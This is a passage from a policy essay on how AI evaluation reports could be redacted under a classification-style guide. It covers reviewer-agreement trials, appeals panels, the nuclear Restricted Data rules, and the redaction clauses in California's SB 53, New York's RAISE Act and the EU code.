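The eight split passages are more useful than the kappa figure because they show which entries need rewriting. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020) describes a real trial of this kind. The trial concerned a legal privilege rather than classified information, but the task was much the same. Two lawyers expert in the Freedom of Information Act separately read 447 paragraphs from Clinton White House files and marked those that an agency could withhold as part of its internal deliberations.

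The lawyers agreed on 372 paragraphs, or 83 percent, with a kappa of 0.67. In 69 of the 75 disagreements, the second lawyer wanted to withhold and the first did not. When they compared notes, they found that many of the disputed paragraphs came from "talking points" and similar documents that prepare an official for a public appearance. Courts had disagreed about whether the privilege covers such documents, so each lawyer's reading of the law was reasonable.

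An evaluator can look for the same sort of cluster by sorting the split passages according to the entries the reviewers cited:

| What the reviewers wrote down | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The same entry, but different decisions | The entry is vague | Add a dividing line or an example |
| Two different entries | The entries overlap | State which one takes priority |
| No entry | The guide has a gap | Add an entry |
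| An entry that plainly gives the other answer | One reviewer slipped | Train the reviewer and leave the entry alone |

Suppose that five of the eight disagreements in the invented trial concern entry 8, on elicitation methods. One passage mentions "a program that compares several answers and keeps the most common one". The first reviewer releases it as a general kind of method, but the second withholds it as software design. Both readings fit the entry, so the evaluator should rewrite the entry. A better version would release any method that someone has already published and withhold only the prompts, data and designs that the testers developed themselves.

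It also matters whether one reviewer is stricter more often than the other. In the invented trial, each reviewer was stricter four times, so neither is generally more cautious. A lopsided result like the lawyers' 69 to 6 suggests that one person is applying a broader rule throughout, and the evaluator needs to find out what it is.

#### Repeating the trial

Discussion alone usually increases agreement between reviewers. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), two researchers checked 91 websites' privacy policies against four questions, and their agreement rose as they met to discuss disagreements and definitions. Their overall kappa was 0.71. But two people who have talked for hours may agree because they remember the conversation, which won't help a new reviewer who has only the guide. The evaluator should therefore add whatever the reviewers settle to the guide's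 entries and repeat the trial with new reviewers and new passages.

Discussion can also push people toward secrecy. Baron and colleagues report that the two lawyers eventually agreed on every paragraph, and their list of changes shows that 62 of the 75 disputed paragraphs ended up withheld. That may have been the right reading of the privilege, but in an evaluator's trial, someone should be assigned to argue on readers' behalf before a disputed passage is marked "withhold."

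A trial like this also can't catch a mistake that both reviewers make. With the first draft of the guide, both would have released the overall score and the scores for Areas A, B and C. Their agreement on those passages would have raised kappa, even though the released scores together reveal the 86 percent. The evaluator therefore still needs an outsider to try to fill in the blanks in the public version.

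## Who could issue an AI evaluation guide and hear challenges to it

The evaluator in the worked example wrote its own guide, applied it to its own report, and could have changed any entry just before publication. A government guide is harder to manipulate because an official with legal authority signs it, and the trained people who apply it can lose their jobs for misusing it. People who think an entry is wrong can also challenge it, in some cases before a panel outside the agency.

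### What gives a government guide force

In the US military, the power to classify belongs to a position, and a senior official must grant it in writing. The Department of Defense requires whoever approves a classification guide to be responsible for the information it covers or to be the senior official in charge of classification. The guide includes that person's signature and the contact details of an office that answers questions about it. Every year, the department checks whether each position still needs the power to classify.

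These officials must take training every year. If they miss it, they normally lose their authority until they complete it. Staff who draft guides for them take the same training but don't gain the power to classify.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets sanctions, from a reprimand to criminal penalties, for anyone who misclassifies nuclear information through a knowing, willful or negligent breach of the rules. As written, this applies to classifying too much as well as too little. An AI company might find it hard to penalize both errors, because an employee who published a dangerous protocol would be in serious trouble, while one who cut a harmless paragraph would probably face no consequences.

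### How challenges and appeals work

A person with access to Restricted Data who thinks that it is wrongly classified is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and the agency may not retaliate. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out three stages:

1. The person's own agency gives a first answer within 60 days. It can rule only on whether someone applied the guide correctly, so it must forward an objection to the guide entry itself to the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification.
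2. If the person is dissatisfied, or has heard nothing after 180 days, they can appeal to that director.
3. The last appeal goes to the head of the larger office that contains the Office of Classification.

The weakness is that the director both makes the initial decisions about Restricted Data and hears appeals against them. The next appeal goes to the director's boss, and nobody outside the department reviews the result.

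Challenges to the classification of National Security Information get a more independent review. Under Obama's order, an impartial official or panel in the agency considers the challenge, and the person who brought it can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members represent the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. They all work for the government, but the agency that classified the information can't decide the case alone.

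Members of the public can't file a formal challenge to Restricted Data, because they don't have access to it. They can propose that the Energy Department declassify a subject, or ask it to review a document. If the department withholds part of the document and the requester appeals, reviewers apply the current guide, but they must also consider whether the withheld information is a candidate for declassification. An appeal about one document can therefore lead to a change in the rule, and this feature would be well worth copying in an AI guide.

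People also have to know they can object. The Department of Defense requires every guide to include a paragraph on how to challenge it. This seems a sensible precaution, since many of the classifiers interviewed in 2014 didn't know the formal rules.

### Four possible issuers

An AI evaluation guide could come from the company that owns the model, an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an independent evaluator such as METR, or a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute. None of them could give it everything that a government classification guide has.

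| | AI company | Industry body | Independent evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named authority | Over its own reports | Only if members agree to follow it | Over its own reports, within its agreements with developers | Over its own reports, and over companies if a law provides for it |
| Trained users | Yes | Could run a shared course | Yes, with a small staff | Yes |
| Penalties | Can discipline staff | Can criticize or expel members | Can discipline its own staff and criticize developers publicly | Can discipline staff; a regulator may also be able to seek fines |
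| Hearing challenges | Would judge its own cuts | Members might judge their rivals' cuts | Could judge developers' cuts if they allow access | Could judge companies' cuts if it has legal access or their consent |
| Main conflict of interest | Bad results can hurt sales | Members pay for it | Needs developers' goodwill | May want to avoid political embarrassment |

**The company** has the information and the staff, and it will usually take the blame if a published detail helps an attacker. But it also gains from cutting an embarrassing result. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, recommends that at least one executive monitor how the company manages serious risks without also running research or product development. As a partial remedy, a company could give that executive the power to sign the guide. The executive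 would still work for the company, but wouldn't be the person trying to get the model released.

**An industry body** could prevent attackers from exploiting cases where one company publishes a detail that another withholds. But the Frontier Model Forum has had little visible success getting members to follow its tiers, even on something as simple as printing a redacted sample question. It would also be awkward for an industry body to hear appeals about trade secrets, since the judges might work for the company most interested in learning them.

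**An independent evaluator** has no products to protect but usually can't see the full text without the developer's permission. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the same code, defines outsiders as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. METR may well have met this test in 2026, but Anthropic could still have vetoed publication of its review. A body that hears appeals would need to be free to publish its decisions as well as make them.

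**A government institute** can ask intelligence specialists what hostile groups already know, which private evaluators can't easily do. But its legal power may be limited. In the United States, it couldn't use Obama's order to classify a company's private test results, although it might be able to classify results from tests done on its behalf.

Staffing may be an even bigger problem. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European code wrote in a statement published with it that the EU's AI Office had exceptional employees but not many of them. They constantly faced urgent deadlines, and it was nobody's job to follow the frontier of AI. A guide written by such an office would quickly go out of date.

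New York's AI safety law has a promising funding model that an appeals panel could also use. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and charges its costs to large AI developers in proportionate shares. The companies can't withdraw the money if they dislike one of the office's decisions.

The best arrangement is probably for the company to sign the guide and for a panel from outside the company to hear appeals. The company could start from entries the industry has agreed on and add its own. The panel could include government and independent specialists, but nobody employed by a rival. The company would have to promise in advance to accept the panel's decisions, at least on ordinary cuts, because otherwise the panel could only give advice.

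The government's timetable is much too slow for AI evaluation reports, because a newer model may replace the one in the report within 180 days. Suppose a researcher believes that a withheld elicitation method (entry 8 in the sample guide) no longer needs protection because a university has published an equivalent one. The researcher sends the company the paper and cites the entry. Someone who didn't make the decision to withhold the method compares the two and answers within ten working days. If that person rejects the challenge, three panel members read the full passage and decide within another 20 working days. They publish the decision with as much of the reasoning as they safely can. If the method was wrongly withheld because of the entry, the company also corrects the guide.

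### Nuclear tests of AI models

US evaluators may already have to follow a government guide when they test a model on nuclear weapons. The rules on Restricted Data in the Code of Federal Regulations apply to any person, including a company, who generates information that might be Restricted Data. Anyone who writes a document that might contain such data must have the Energy Department review it before publishing it.

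If the company did the work without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can rule that it is Restricted Data, and they can't delegate the decision. The department then has to announce the ruling in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice doesn't have to reveal any details, and it must protect the company's interests as well as national security. It isn't entirely clear how this process fits with the rule that new nuclear information counts as classified from the start. A cautious company would presumably treat a doubtful result as secret until the department answered.

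In the best-known attempt to enforce these rules against a private party, the government persuaded a federal judge in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had based it on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law could apply to work like Morland's.

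Like Morland, a language model could combine public facts into a classified statement, and the company's staff might not realize it had done so. They would also struggle to grade the test, because the correct answers may be classified and the "no comment" policy bars officials from confirming them to people without clearance.

Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024. The agency's own specialists test Claude models. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the specialists give the company only high-level measures and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

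In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the agency had also drawn up a list of risk indicators to help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the indicators to build a program that flags suspicious conversations, and reported about 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests.

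The indicators work rather like the "Unclassified" note in a defense guide, because they give people without access to the secret something they can use. But they solved a problem between the agency and the company, and readers of Anthropic's system card still get no nuclear results, although they do get scores for biology tests, which no government guide covers. A guide can protect information very well without producing a useful public report, unless someone also has the job of deciding what the public can know.

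Some results of nuclear evaluations could probably be published safely. The Energy Department presumes that the yield range of a US nuclear test is unclassified, so officials might approve a sentence such as "the model gave no more help than a university library". If they refused, a company with access could presumably use the ordinary challenge procedure. But the final appeal would go to an official below the Secretary, and no outside panel could intervene. AI evaluators would do better to copy the risk indicators than this appeal system.

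### What the law lets developers cut

For other subjects, developers in the United States and Europe have to consider two state laws and the EU code. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, which train models with very large amounts of computing power, to publish a report when they release a new model. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results in that report. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the clause on redactions.

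New York's RAISE Act has a nearly identical clause. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the EU code, developers publish a summary of their risk report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. They can skip the summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, certain existing models.

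| | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Cuts necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law | Removals that keep safety and security measures effective and protect sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to describe cuts | The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for the cut allows | None in the clause on published summaries |
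| Who gets the full text | The clause doesn't require the developer to give it to anyone | The EU's AI Office, except for cuts that national security law requires |
| How long the developer keeps it | Five years | At least ten years after the model's release, for detailed records of the tests and safeguards |

The grounds for cuts in the state laws resemble the "reason" column in a defense guide, but a guide also connects each reason to a specific detail. "Public safety" names a subject, as "weapons systems" does, but doesn't explain who could use the missing passage or how. The duty to justify a cut might require more than a one-word label, but neither clause specifies how much more. A developer with a public guide could meet the duty fairly easily by citing the entry and its reason next to each cut.

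The state clauses are stricter than a typical guide in one respect, because a redaction must be "necessary" as well as on the list. The law firm Davis Polk quotes the same word in its summary of New York's act. But unlike Obama's order, the clauses don't require an end date for redactions, and after five years a developer could apparently delete the full text without ever having published it.

Neither state requires a developer to explain an ordinary omission. The law requires a summary of each assessment, and summaries leave things out. A developer that omits the wording of a staff survey, as Anthropic did in February 2026, probably hasn't made a "redaction" that it must describe. Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might cover the worst omissions, but it doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

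#### Who would notice an improper cut

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The New York State Legislature set the same maximum for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, but its act gives private citizens no right to sue. A reader who suspects an improper redaction could write to the attorney general, but the redaction clause doesn't assign anyone to routinely compare the full and public versions.

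The EU's arrangement is better in this respect. Developers who sign the code must give the AI Office their full risk report by the time they release the model, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report. Someone outside the company can therefore check whether the public summary is fair. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026, as the start date for the European Commission's enforcement. However, the clause on public summaries gives readers no way to ask the AI Office to examine a particular cut.

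### Should misuse and commercial cuts have separate labels?

The state laws and the EU code all let developers cut commercial information. US officials may not classify anything to restrain competition, but US agencies also withhold companies' trade secrets under a separate legal exemption, which narrows the practical difference. An AI guide could likewise separate the two kinds of withholding by labeling each cut "misuse" or "commercial".

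The best argument for labeling safety cuts and trade-secret cuts separately is that they need different judges. A biologist can assess whether a protocol would help an attacker but may not know whether a training method is valuable to a competitor. The reasons for the cuts also expire at different times, and a combined label could let a developer withhold trade secrets in the name of public safety.

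Labels can also do harm. If a report on a model's safeguards labels a cut "misuse" in the paragraph about one filter, an attacker learns which filter to examine. A "commercial" label could likewise show a competitor where to look. The state laws account for this problem by requiring a description of the cut only as far as the reason for it permits.

Some passages also belong under both headings. A new elicitation method might be worth millions to a competitor and also help someone misuse the model. A developer that had to choose one label would probably choose the more respectable one. If no outsider checks the labels, readers have to take the developer's word for them, and METR's minor objections to Anthropic's labels in 2026 suggest that even careful people will disagree about borderline cases.

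Separate labels still seem right, provided that a passage can have both. The misuse reason may expire while the commercial one remains, and readers should then be able to see that the passage is still secret only for commercial reasons. Where a label beside the text would help an attacker, the developer could instead give a count at the end, such as "four cuts for misuse, six for commercial reasons, two for both". An outside reviewer would have to confirm the count, because readers couldn't check it.

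### Can the guide itself be public?

The Department of Defense does not authorize public release of its classification guides, even when every entry in them is unclassified, because a collection of harmless entries may reveal which information is critical. For example, an enemy who read that a missile's range is Unclassified but its response to one kind of jamming is Secret would know which kind of jamming to study.

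The same could happen with an AI guide, depending on how specific the entries are. An attacker would learn nothing new from "A way past one of the model's safeguards", since everyone knows that developers protect such information. But an entry that named a particular organism and a difficult step in growing it would help an attacker's research. Most entries in the sample guide are general and could be public.

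Entry 3 is an exception because it identifies Area D as the sensitive part of the test. The revised report gives only a joint score for Areas A and D, so readers can't be sure which one the evaluator is protecting unless they also have the guide. A specialist might still guess if the evaluator described what each area covers.

If the whole guide were secret, outside critics couldn't tell whether a cut followed an existing rule or one the company had just made up. They also couldn't object to a bad entry before it affected a report. In the government's system, formal challengers have access to the classified information, but most people who want to challenge an AI company won't have access to its protected text. With a public guide, they can dispute a rule without seeing that text, as the researcher did who showed that an equivalent elicitation method had already been published.

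A guide with a public core and a restricted annex would keep most of these benefits. The public version of entry 3 could refer to "the score for any area that the evaluator marked as sensitive before the test", and the annex would name Area D. The company would give the annex to its reviewers and the appeals panel. The Energy Department has done something similar with its guide to historical records, which the public can read with some entries deleted.

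Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a comparable split for reports. They designed a single standard to satisfy California, New York and the EU, and intend its indicators of insider threats mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

The annex could easily grow until the public core was worthless. To prevent this, each annex entry should have a public line with a number, a reason and an end date, so that readers can count the hidden entries and ask why any remain hidden past their end dates. The Defense Department similarly gives a guide an unclassified title or number when its real title is classified. The annex should also contain only the specific names and details that would help an attacker, never a whole class of results such as "failed safeguard tests".

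Even the public lines could reveal something through their timing. If a company tested a new model on Monday and added the public line for a hidden biology entry on Tuesday, readers would infer that the test had found something sensitive in biology. The company could apply the new entry immediately but wait until the next scheduled revision to add its public line, along with any others from the same period. It should tell the appeals panel about the entry immediately, because otherwise it could use the delay to hide a cut it couldn't justify.
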